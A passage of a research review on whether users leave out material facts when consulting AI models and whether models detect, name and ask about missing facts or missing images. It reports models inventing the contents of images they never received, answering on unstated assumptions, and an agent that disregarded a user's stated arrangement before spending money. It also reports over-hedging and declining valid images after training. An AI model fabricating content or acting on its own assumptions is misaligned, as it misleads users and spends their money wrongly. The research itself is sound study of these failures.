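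Small omissions can matter a lot. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent answers, which is fair because the shared symptoms were already worrying. But the scenario included the sudden onset, so one question would probably have brought it out.

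These participants had almost no reason to conceal anything. The illness wasn't theirs, and the facts were on the screen, mixed with irrelevant details about the patient's life. (One person did seem to hold something back, to test the model's suggestions against it later.) The study is therefore good evidence that people often leave out important facts innocently, but it can't show how often real patients do so on purpose. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are old.

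### Real symptoms and newer models

In a much larger study since then, Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 American Fitbit app users with their own symptoms to one of five chatbots (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026, *SymptomAI*). One was Gemini 2.0 Flash with very few extra instructions, so users decided what to mention. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard topics doctors learn to ask about, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

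The researchers counted a chatbot as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewers were on average about 28% more accurate than the first chatbot, and each was more accurate individually. Interviews on standard topics led to 78% accuracy and interviews using the model's own questions led to 72%, a difference that could easily be chance.

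This is the strongest evidence for asking. Many of these people evidently knew something useful that they didn't mention until a chatbot asked. But the study is weak evidence about people who won't answer. About 40,000 users enrolled, and roughly a third completed a conversation. Only 1,228 of those had a usable diagnosis to compare, and the researchers had already removed conversations with too little information to support any diagnosis. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also well behind current models, which may ask more without special instructions.

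In the 130-person trial by Sayres and colleagues, the ordinary assistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked nothing in 90% of its first replies, so most people had no question to answer at that point. In an earlier study of ten people, nine answered at least one question from a version that gave its answer first, and all ten did with a version that asked first. One participant said they regularly had trouble working out how much to tell an assistant.

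When long answers buried the questions, users still supplied some facts in other ways. After getting an answer that was too general, one woman gave her age and asked for a more specific one.

A user can also report every symptom and still mislead the assistant by sounding unworried. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and others, who added remarks in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the remarks multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by nearly 12 (plausible range about 4 to 37), and the change was usually towards less urgent care. Someone who repeats a relative's reassurance isn't hiding anything, so an assistant should ask about the symptom itself and not only whether the user is worried.

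### What patients keep from doctors

People also withhold things on purpose, even when it could harm them. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 4,510 American adults online about whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as that they disagreed with a recommendation, hadn't understood instructions or were taking a certain medication. In a sample with an average age of 36, 81% had done so at least once, compared with 61% in a sample aged 50 and over.

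The table gives the share of withheld items for which people chose each reason. They could choose more than one.

| Reason | Younger sample | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't want to be judged or lectured | 82% | 64% |
| Didn't want to hear how bad the behaviour was | 76% | 61% |
| Was embarrassed | 61% | 50% |
| Didn't want to take up more of the clinician's time | 45% | 36% |
| Didn't think it mattered | 39% | 33% |
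| Didn't want it in the medical record | 35% | 31% |
| Didn't want to make a difficult change the clinician would recommend | 33% | 35% |

A clinician could address some of these reasons by asking about the missing fact and explaining why it matters. The last reason is closer to strategy, because the patient leaves something out to avoid unwelcome advice. So people can also want to steer an adviser outside quarrels and lawsuits, although most of the reasons in the table have more to do with shame.

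The survey can't show what share of all omissions is deliberate, because someone who didn't know a supplement mattered wouldn't say they had "avoided" mentioning it. The figures also count anyone who had withheld one of the seven things even once, and the samples weren't representative of the country.

*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers the same two samples and more serious facts. Among people who had experienced abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts, 48% of the younger sample and 40% of the older one had kept at least one of these from a clinician. For abuse alone, the figure was 42% in both samples. Embarrassment was the most common reason in this study, ahead of not wanting to be judged.

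This complicates the earlier inference that three insults are probably the worst of it. An ashamed user may show the insults but leave out the time their partner hit them. An assistant that assumed it had seen the worst would then underestimate the harm, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Whether people tell machines more

The evidence is mixed on whether people find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a doctor. They might, because a chatbot can't give them a disapproving look and isn't in a hurry.

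Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor over chat, or a chatbot. The conversation was the same in each group and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor over chat and 3.85 with the chatbot. People did not feel less constrained with the chatbot than with a doctor.

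The gap between the chatbot and the doctor over chat could be due to chance, however, so part of the reluctance may come from typing instead of talking. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the doctor over chat was human, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 7, that group's agreement that they had chatted with a machine averaged 5.1, against 5.9 in the chatbot group. Nor did anyone disclose anything real. Participants said how willing they would be to tell an imaginary chatbot about hallucinations, which is quite different from deciding whether to tell a real one.

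Other work suggests the opposite. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, an interview study, many participants said they would be less anxious with a chatbot than with a human therapist, especially about sensitive subjects. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey partly about sexual health, most people were "somewhat comfortable" giving information to chatbots. They were more comfortable sharing sensitive health facts than identifying details.

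That difference may explain some of the disagreement. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they told assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Six found it freer or easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, largely because they didn't expect it to judge them. Three told it less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking about the company that would store what they said. Another participant used ChatGPT without an account because they feared the chatbot itself would judge them.

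Taheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if the images went to a technology company. People seem to care at least as much about what happens to the information afterwards as about whether a person or a machine receives it.

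Some of the 12 had kept quiet simply because the AI hadn't asked. A participant with a spinal cord injury said that AI "doesn't ask questions about it", whereas people do. Another had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair but not their condition, which they would have named if asked. An assistant could learn facts like these with very little effort. But a blind participant made a rule of telling assistants only how to present information, and the diagnosis wouldn't change the answer to most of that person's requests.

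### Facts that hurt the person who tells them

The hardest facts to obtain are those that damage the user's own position. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, studied them in simulated legal consultations based on 1,000 Chinese criminal cases. A language model extracted each case's facts and sorted them as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the defendant. A second model played the defendant, with instructions that discouraged it from revealing the unfavourable facts, and a third played the lawyer.

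The lawyer could use several styles of questioning taken from legal practice. It could invite the client to describe the whole day, pin down a time or an object, check one detail against another, or confront the client with a gap in the story. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) chose a style at each turn, and by the end of the conversation it had beaten every fixed style. A lawyer with no guidance on style did worst. In the cases with more detail, open questions started slowly but finished second.

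It makes sense for a lawyer to change approach as a conversation develops, but all of these results come from simulated users. The method also assumes that the client will reveal an unfavourable fact once the question is specific and appropriate enough, which is what one would want to find out about real people. The score averages how closely each fact the lawyer has obtained matches something true in the case file. It doesn't measure how much the client still conceals, so a lawyer could score well while the most damaging fact stayed hidden.

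Confrontation may also work badly outside a simulation. Patients say they keep quiet mainly because they don't want to be judged, and a question that points out a gap in their account could easily feel like judgement.

### What a question can recover

Suppose 100 users have each left out a material fact. In this invented example, 60 didn't know it mattered, 30 found it hard to say, and 10 wanted a better verdict. When the assistant asks, 90% of the first group supply the fact, as do 50% of the second and 10% of the third.

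| Why the fact was missing | Users | Supply it when asked | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know it mattered | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Found it hard to say | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Wanted a better verdict | 10 | 1 | 9 |

One question recovers 70 of the 100 facts. Among users who leave a fact out, the share doing so strategically rises from one in ten before the question to nearly one in three after it. Even so, half of those who still haven't answered found the fact hard to say, and an assistant that assumes they are all being strategic will be wrong more often than right.

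The result depends heavily on the starting mix of reasons. If 40 of the 100 users wanted a better verdict, 40 didn't know the fact mattered and 20 found it hard to say, the question would recover only half the facts, and 72% of the users who stayed silent would be those who wanted a better verdict. That mix could be closer to the truth for quarrels, but nobody has measured it. Nearly all the evidence on omission comes from medicine, where misleading the doctor usually hurts the patient. Someone who wants to hear that their partner was in the wrong has more to gain from leaving things out.

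The table also doesn't account for lies. A strategic user may answer the question falsely, and the assistant will then count the fact as recovered. Asking for something harder to invent, such as the messages from the day before the quarrel, gives some protection, but the user still chooses what to paste.

Users can't supply facts they don't know, such as why the partner wrote the messages or what a blood test would show. Supplying a fact also doesn't help if the assistant ignores it. Five of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed said an assistant had overlooked a physical limitation they had told it about. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, told an assistant they felt unwell, and it suggested getting up for a walk.

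When a fact may be hard to disclose, the assistant can explain why it is asking and offer help that the user can act on without replying. None of these studies tested such wording, but the assistant might tell the user with three hostile messages: "Has your partner ever hurt you, or are you afraid they might? You don't have to tell me, but it would change my advice. If so, a domestic violence service can help you plan what to do, even if you aren't sure you want to leave."

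## Whether models notice what is missing from a written account

To recover a fact the user left out, an assistant must detect that something is missing, identify it, act on that by asking or by qualifying its answer, and judge when it knows enough to answer. If a tenant writes, "My landlord says I have to leave by Friday. Do I?", the assistant might not realise that the answer depends on facts the tenant hasn't given. It might realise this but ask about the rent when it needs the date on the notice. It might know that the date matters and still answer as if the notice were valid. Or it might ask for the date and then answer without finding out which state the tenant lives in.

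If an assistant got each of the four steps right 80% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would get all four right in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). The remedy depends on which step fails, since telling an assistant to ask more questions won't help much if it asks the wrong ones.

### Detecting a gap

Missing facts are harder to spot than unclear wording. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there are versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014, and a model with this information can detect the ambiguity from the question alone. Huang and colleagues distinguish such questions from underspecified queries, which can be clearly worded. The wording of the tenant's question doesn't show that the date on the notice is missing, and a model's answer can rely on an assumed date without stating it. Results on ambiguous questions therefore probably overstate how well models detect missing facts.

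Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. They asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous and, separately, to answer it. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. (The paper's text describes the two Claude models as version 3.5, but one of its results tables lists version 4.5.) The table shows six of the ten models, working without any documents.

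| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Models often recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, which is the basis for the "knowing" in the title. But they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, as the second column shows, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished between the two kinds. The first column therefore overstates how well these models could tell whether a question was ambiguous.

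In August 2026, Huang and colleagues released MT-InfoSeek, a set of tests in which they can calculate exactly what is missing. They call a set of facts sufficient if learning those facts would settle the answer, whatever the facts turned out to be. The number of facts in the smallest sufficient set, k, measures how much is missing.

For example, suppose a hidden animal must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three facts are enough to identify it: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. Any two of them may leave more than one animal possible.

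- Without the feathers, a penguin looks like a turtle, since both lay eggs and have no gills.
- Without the eggs, a dolphin looks like a turtle, since neither has gills or feathers.
- Without the gills, a shark looks like a turtle if it lays eggs and like a dolphin if it doesn't.

So k is 3. A model may need only one question, because a "yes" to gills means a shark, but that answer isn't guaranteed.

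MT-InfoSeek has 9,006 tasks of this general form, drawn from logic puzzles, school mathematics, gene regulation, clinical guidelines and the game Twenty Questions. In the logic puzzles, the researchers asked models how many facts were missing, with zero to four and "not sure" as the options. Models answered "zero" for only 0.6% of the problems with missing facts, but when two or more were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

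The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. The 0.6% also makes the models look better than they are, because asking how many facts are missing strongly hints that some are, while a tenant who asks about an eviction gives no such hint.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, tested whether models notice missing details in something closer to a real request. They started from 432 Chinese civil judgments and wrote two consultations for each, one complete and one without details that were decisive for the court's ruling. They told ten models to ask a question if essential details were missing and otherwise to predict the verdict. They then scored how well each model distinguished complete consultations from incomplete ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.72, just ahead of GPT-5.6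 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even with explicit instructions to look for gaps, these recent models scored closer to random guessing than to perfect.

### Naming the missing fact

A model may detect that facts are missing without being able to identify them. When Huang and colleagues let models choose which facts they needed in the logic puzzles, no model chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little. The same models solved the puzzles correctly when given the missing values, so the difficulty was in identifying what was missing. The test is strict because one wrong choice out of three counts as a complete failure, whereas an assistant in a real conversation has further chances to ask.

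The most relevant test for people seeking legal advice is *InsufficiencyBench* (2026). It has 58 base questions and 144 variants that lack legally material information, covering six areas of law and 24 American jurisdictions. Practising attorneys annotated them. Across ten frontier models, median recall was 0.44, so a typical model identified fewer than half of the missing elements. No model scored above 0.46 on F2.

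F2 combines two measures:

F2 = 5 × P × R ÷ (4 × P + R)

Recall (R) is the share of the missing facts that the model names. Precision (P) is the share of the facts it names that are truly missing and material. F2 gives recall more weight, on the view that overlooking a material fact is worse than mentioning an unnecessary one.

Suppose the tenant's question lacks two material facts, the date on the notice and the state. One assistant names only the date. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F2 is 2.5 ÷ 4.5 = 0.56. Another lists ten things it hasn't been told, including the date and the state. Its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, so its F2 is also 0.56 (1 ÷ 1.8). Both scores are higher than that of any model in the study.

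The two assistants make different mistakes, and so did the models in *InsufficiencyBench*. Some hedged indiscriminately, while others made up assumptions and answered without stating them. Ten caveats leave the tenant to work out which two matter, and an unstated assumption may result in confident advice based on another state's law. F2 alone doesn't distinguish these failures, so it helps to test complete questions as well. None of the ten models both flagged the gaps in deficient questions and answered the complete ones directly.

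Zhang and colleagues tested separately whether models could detect a gap and whether they could name what was missing. For the second test, they required models to ask a question whenever a consultation was incomplete. A model passed a case if, within two rounds, it asked at least one question that concerned a disputed point and had an answer in the case file. Claude Opus 5 passed in 74% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73%. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, was better at detecting gaps than all five open-weight general models, but most of the general models beat it at asking useful questions. Models did worst when the dispute was about an amount of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered through the account.

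Models can also detect a gap but misdescribe it. When Su and Cardie's models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited shared names more often than people did and unclear scope much less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. "Is my partner abusive?", sent with three messages, has a similar problem because the user could be asking about the messages or the whole relationship.

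In medicine, the order of questions also matters. Huang and colleagues took diagnostic flowcharts from guidelines and textbooks, where each finding determines what to ask next. For the patient with upper-limb pain, the question about finger colour follows only if the pain is worst in the hand. If it is worst in the forearm, the next question is about redness. Models that followed the correct order reached the right conclusion more often, even among conversations in which they had collected every necessary fact. The number of necessary facts a model collected mattered most, and order generally came second.

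Order still mattered when the researchers gave the models the flowcharts word for word. But a model that asks in the wrong order may have misunderstood the flowchart, and would then misread the answers too, so this doesn't prove that asking in the wrong order causes the wrong diagnosis. The practical advice is sensible either way. In the case of the three hostile messages, the assistant should ask early whether the user is afraid, because the answer determines whether it should then ask about safety or about what the quarrel was over.

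### Acting on the gap

Even when models recognised that a question was ambiguous, they rarely did anything about it. In Su and Cardie's study, Claude Haiku was the model most likely to ask for clarification, but it did so for only 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the clear ones, so ambiguity didn't make it more likely to ask.

Supplying documents made models ask clarifying questions even less often. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but Claude Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and Haiku's halved. The passages seem to have made the questions look answerable without making them less ambiguous. Lou and Shin cite a finding by Joren and others that models grow more confident as they receive more context, even if it still isn't enough. This is worrying when users select the evidence, because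 someone who pastes in forty pages of messages may get fewer questions than someone who pastes in three, even if all forty pages come from the same side.

The 5% figure is too harsh in one respect, because conditional answers get no credit. If a reply listed the actors from all three versions of *Annie*, Su and Cardie would count it as an ordinary answer.

In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues had 16 undergraduates read about real cases for two minutes each and then, from memory, write to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Students without legal training included 68% of the key details, and law students included 87%. The researchers then gave the incomplete messages to three models and sorted the replies into finer categories.

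| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the information was inadequate | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Gave general advice covering the different possibilities | 32% | 35% | 27% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the missing details | 20% | 25% | 32% |
| Predicted the verdict anyway | 41% | 34% | 36% |

Zhang and colleagues stress how rarely models said that the information was inadequate. But if we also count the conditional answers in the second row, 32–41% of replies alerted the user to the gap in some way, and 59–68% did not. The figures for direct predictions resemble an earlier result from Yang and others, cited by Lou and Shin, in which models filled in omitted facts without saying so 41% of the time.

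In one of these cases, a neighbour's sheep had eaten the user's crops, and the user had taken a sheep in return. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. The neighbour then took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the user's field. Kimi K2.5 replied that "you can absolutely sue her" and recommended going to court. It never asked what the document said, although the user might have agreed in it to give up the cornstalks.

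Earlier work found similar failures. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer or lacked necessary context. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could internally represent that a problem was unsolvable without stating this in their answers. This drawback of reasoning training may be avoidable, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing what the training rewards improved abstention.

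Models also rarely ask for missing information when answering everyday requests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. Models ranging from 8 billion to over 120 billion parameters asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and the larger ones were not clearly better.

Some newer models ask more clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), models operated a computer on behalf of simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 12% of the time. No other model exceeded 5%. But across all the models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had omitted. Another 53% were about a requirement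 the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

A model can also make the right decision and carry it out badly. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested whether models knew when to ask a question, when to propose relaxing one of the user's preferences and when to go ahead. GPT-6 Astra gave a fully acceptable response only 51% of the time. In a typical failure, it correctly decided to ask, but its question was too vague. When the researchers spelled out what a response had to contain, its score rose to 94%.

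This suggests that much of the remaining problem in the newest models comes from how they express what they have detected, which developers could partly fix with better standing instructions. Users are unlikely to write these themselves. Developers would also need to check for side effects, because in the unemployment insurance study, stronger instructions made GPT 5.2 withhold verdicts it should have given.

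Unstated assumptions do more harm when a model can spend the user's money. In one task from *EA-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 was buying camping equipment for a group, and someone called Sam had conditionally promised to bring sleeping pads. The model decided on its own not to count the promise and ordered four pads, which was wrong. It passed the same task when the instructions were complete. Its report mentioned that it had left out Sam's promise, so an attentive user could have caught the error, but only after the purchase.

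### Stopping once enough is known

Models that do ask often stop too soon, as one would expect if they underestimate how much is missing. In Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles, asking good questions early predicted success when only one fact was missing. When three were missing, it did not, and models that continued for more turns did better. For 12 of 14 models, conversations with a bad first question but a good second one ended with enough information almost as often as those that started well, within five percentage points. These are correlations between models, so they don't show that forcing a weak model to ask more questions would help. In one set of mathematics problems, limiting models to one question per turn made many of them give up early and guess.

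In Twenty Questions, models quickly ruled out most of the possibilities but had trouble separating the last few, which tended to be similar. Models may have the same difficulty with quarrels. A few questions can establish that a couple argue a lot and that one of them sends cruel messages. But telling a miserable relationship from a controlling one takes more specific questions, such as what happens when the user wants to see friends.

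Collecting the facts doesn't guarantee the right answer either. When Huang and colleagues gave several models every question and reply from the same finished game, some identified the hidden object much more reliably than others.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this questioning improves the final answer. They had models predict whether a Chinese court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the plaintiff's claims. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than confusing either with "partly supported".

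| What the model had | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete account and answers to off-target questions | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Incomplete account only | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Incomplete account and up to three rounds of its own questions | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Incomplete account and answers that supplied the missing facts | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Complete account | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

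When the models asked their own questions, they closed between 26% and 40% of the gap between an incomplete account and a complete one. Asking off-target questions led to worse results than asking none, perhaps because the extra conversation made the models treat the case as better understood than it was. The researchers prepared the conversations with off-target and fact-finding questions in advance, so differences in wording may account for some of the effect. The user in these tests was a language model instructed to answer relevant questions from the case file, and most real people know less about their own case.

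A model can ask a relevant question and still fail if the user doesn't know the answer. In one task from *PersonaCUABench*, a model asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. On information tasks, when a model asked about an omitted requirement, it then satisfied that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request included the same requirements. An assistant should therefore check that a reply makes sense before deciding that it has enough information.

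Models can also keep asking questions for too long. *EA-Bench* describes models wasting users' time by asking for information that was already in the task files, and half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* had the same fault. The assistant should look for the date on the notice in the photograph the tenant has already uploaded before asking the tenant for it.

Knowing when to stop is hardest when the user is sure of something that isn't true. *DLawBench* (2026) tests models on legal consultations and separates what the client believes from what the court record shows. Models did worse with the clients who most needed professional guidance, and sometimes based their analysis on a client's misunderstanding of the law. If a tenant writes "The notice was illegal, so how much can I claim?", the assistant may treat the main issue as settled and go straight to the amount without asking what made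 the notice illegal.

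## Whether models notice what a photograph does not show

A tenant who writes "The notice was illegal" gives the assistant a premise that may be false. Someone who asks "Is this mole dangerous?" also assumes something, that the assistant has received a photograph of the mole and that the photograph shows enough to answer the question. This assumption can be wrong in four ways, each with a different remedy.

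- The photograph may be missing, because the upload failed or the user forgot to attach it. The assistant only has to say so.
- Blur, glare or darkness may hide the detail that matters. A second photograph usually helps.
- Something may block the object, or part of it may lie outside the frame. The assistant should say what to move.
- The answer may depend on something a camera can't record, such as whether a lump is hard or what a mushroom smells like. More photographs won't help.

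### Answering about an image that never arrived

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without any image. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, birds, maps and handwriting. GPT-5 checked each reply for any mention of a missing image or sign of doubt. A reply with neither counted as a *mirage*, because the model had invented the whole image. In an ordinary hallucination, the model adds false details to a real image.

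The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have newer versions. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When they were instructed to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to transcribe a handwritten note, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro produced "I'm sorry, I'm just not strong enough." If a screenshot of a partner's messages failed to upload, an assistant that behaved like this could invent the messages and judge the partner by them.

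For the medical cases, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent image, including a picture of the user's own mole, 200 times each. Many replies reported nothing wrong or gave no diagnosis, but more named a disease. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common diagnoses. In the main test, GPT-5 made the opposite error and reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality. Someone wrongly told that their X-ray is clear may not see a doctor, while someone wrongly told that they have melanoma probably will, and the doctor will look at the mole.

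Two details make the results less alarming for ordinary users. The diagnosis prompts misled the model by stating that there was one attachment. The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, and found that the consumer apps noticed missing images more often. However, adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a message seemed to remove the apps' advantage. A user who writes "see the attached photo" but forgets to attach it might accidentally have the same effect.

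Newer models also answer when they shouldn't. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a black image or a genuine image that didn't match the question. Its error rates are shares of all images, including the valid ones, so the table converts four models' results into shares of the black and mismatched images.

| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Called the image relevant when told to classify it |
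|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |

(A separate table in the paper, on answer quality, lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead of the newer versions.)

The figures in the first column are probably too high. The model judge looked only for uncertainty in the reply, so it could also count a correct description of the wrong picture as a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a description of the image the model actually received. By that measure, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 45% of useless images, compared with at least 70% when the judge saw only the reply.

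The second column resembles the results for written questions, where models often recognised a gap when asked about it but ignored it when answering. Recognition also depends on the type of question. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from its questions, Gemma-4-31B refused to answer 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other models never refused.

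### Why a model can do well without looking

Ahmed and colleagues blame training. In ordinary training data, a question about an image comes with the right image, so a model never learns to decline. A model that ignores images may also lose very little by doing so:

L(ignores the image) − L(uses the image) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

L is the lowest average training loss that a model of each kind can reach. A is the answer, Q is the question and V is the image. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains given both the question and the image.

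A model gains less from looking at an image when the answer is easier to guess from the question. For example, suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 90% of the X-rays in the training data, and the X-ray always shows whether there is one. Looking at the image then reduces the loss by 0.47 bits per question. If half of the X-rays showed a fracture, it would reduce the loss by 1 bit.

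The answers to many questions in standard tests are easy to guess. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. A small text-only model, trained on a chest X-ray test with the images removed, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the photograph. But when someone sends a photograph and asks "What is this?", the question contains far fewer clues than a test question, so an assistant that guesses will probably be wrong more often.

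### Checking whether the model used the image

A model may also ignore an image it has received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of open-weight models. They compared each model's replies with and without the image. They labelled the reply with the image mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar wording, and not mirage-like if the model without the image said that it couldn't answer.

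They then had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. These pairs made it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognizing the topic. Finally, they trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it processed the image, question and reply.

A basic probe given one reply at a time was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Guessing would score 50%. A probe that used the difference between the two replies in a pair reached 92% and 77%. An assistant normally has only one reply to check, so the lower figures are closer to what a product could achieve. The labels are also imperfect, because a model may give the same answer twice when the question suggests it and the image confirms it.

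Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes. A model may form a false internal picture, or it may answer from the wording without forming any picture. If they are right, removing easy-to-guess questions from the training data would help only with the second.

Miah and colleagues' detector uses a separate image model called CLIP to score how well parts of the image match the question, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the model giving the answer. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer. On its own, this check let through 10% of the useless images. But in one set of chest X-rays, it was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from a different one. This suggests it may miss a photograph of the wrong mole, even though it can catch a photograph of a dog sent in place of a mole.

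Models can also be trained to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question with the right image, a black image, an unrelated image and a wrong image of the same kind, and trained them to decline in the last three cases. Across ten models, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | Error | Before | After |
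|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Answered as if it were valid | 74% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Answered as if it were valid | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Answered as if it were valid | 38% | 24% |
| Right image | Failed to answer | 3% | 15% |

The last row shows the drawback of the training, which is that the model declines some valid images. The rate varied a good deal between runs, and in the worst run of another model, InternVL3-8B, it reached 44%. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images alone raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%, so more practice with ordinary image questions can make the problem worse.

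The trained model also declined to answer more often when the researchers blurred valid images, up from 29% to 63% in one run. This suggests that the effect of the training extends to bad photographs. But its trained response was "I can't answer this question from this image", which doesn't tell the user how to take a better one.

### Asking for a better view

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) adapts seven existing datasets to test whether models ask for the change that would make an image useful.

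| Dataset | Problem with the first image | Request that could help |
|---|---|---|
| ROD | Blocks hide an object | Move the blocks |
| VSOD | Something hides a person in a video | Show an earlier or later frame |
| MVP-N | The view of an object is uninformative | Rotate the object or move the camera |
| ImageNet-C | The image quality is poor | Improve the quality |
| QuickDraw | A sketch has too few lines | Draw more |
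| ChangeIt | A video frame doesn't yet show the key object or action | Show an earlier or later frame |
| MS-COCO | A crop cuts off most of the object | Zoom out or move the camera |

Each question in the main test offered the model four possible answers, an "I do not know" option, and one or more requests. A valid request gave the model a new image and another turn. A wrong answer or "I do not know" counted as a failure and ended the attempt. The researchers removed questions that models often got right from the first image, leaving 7,557 of the original 17,909.

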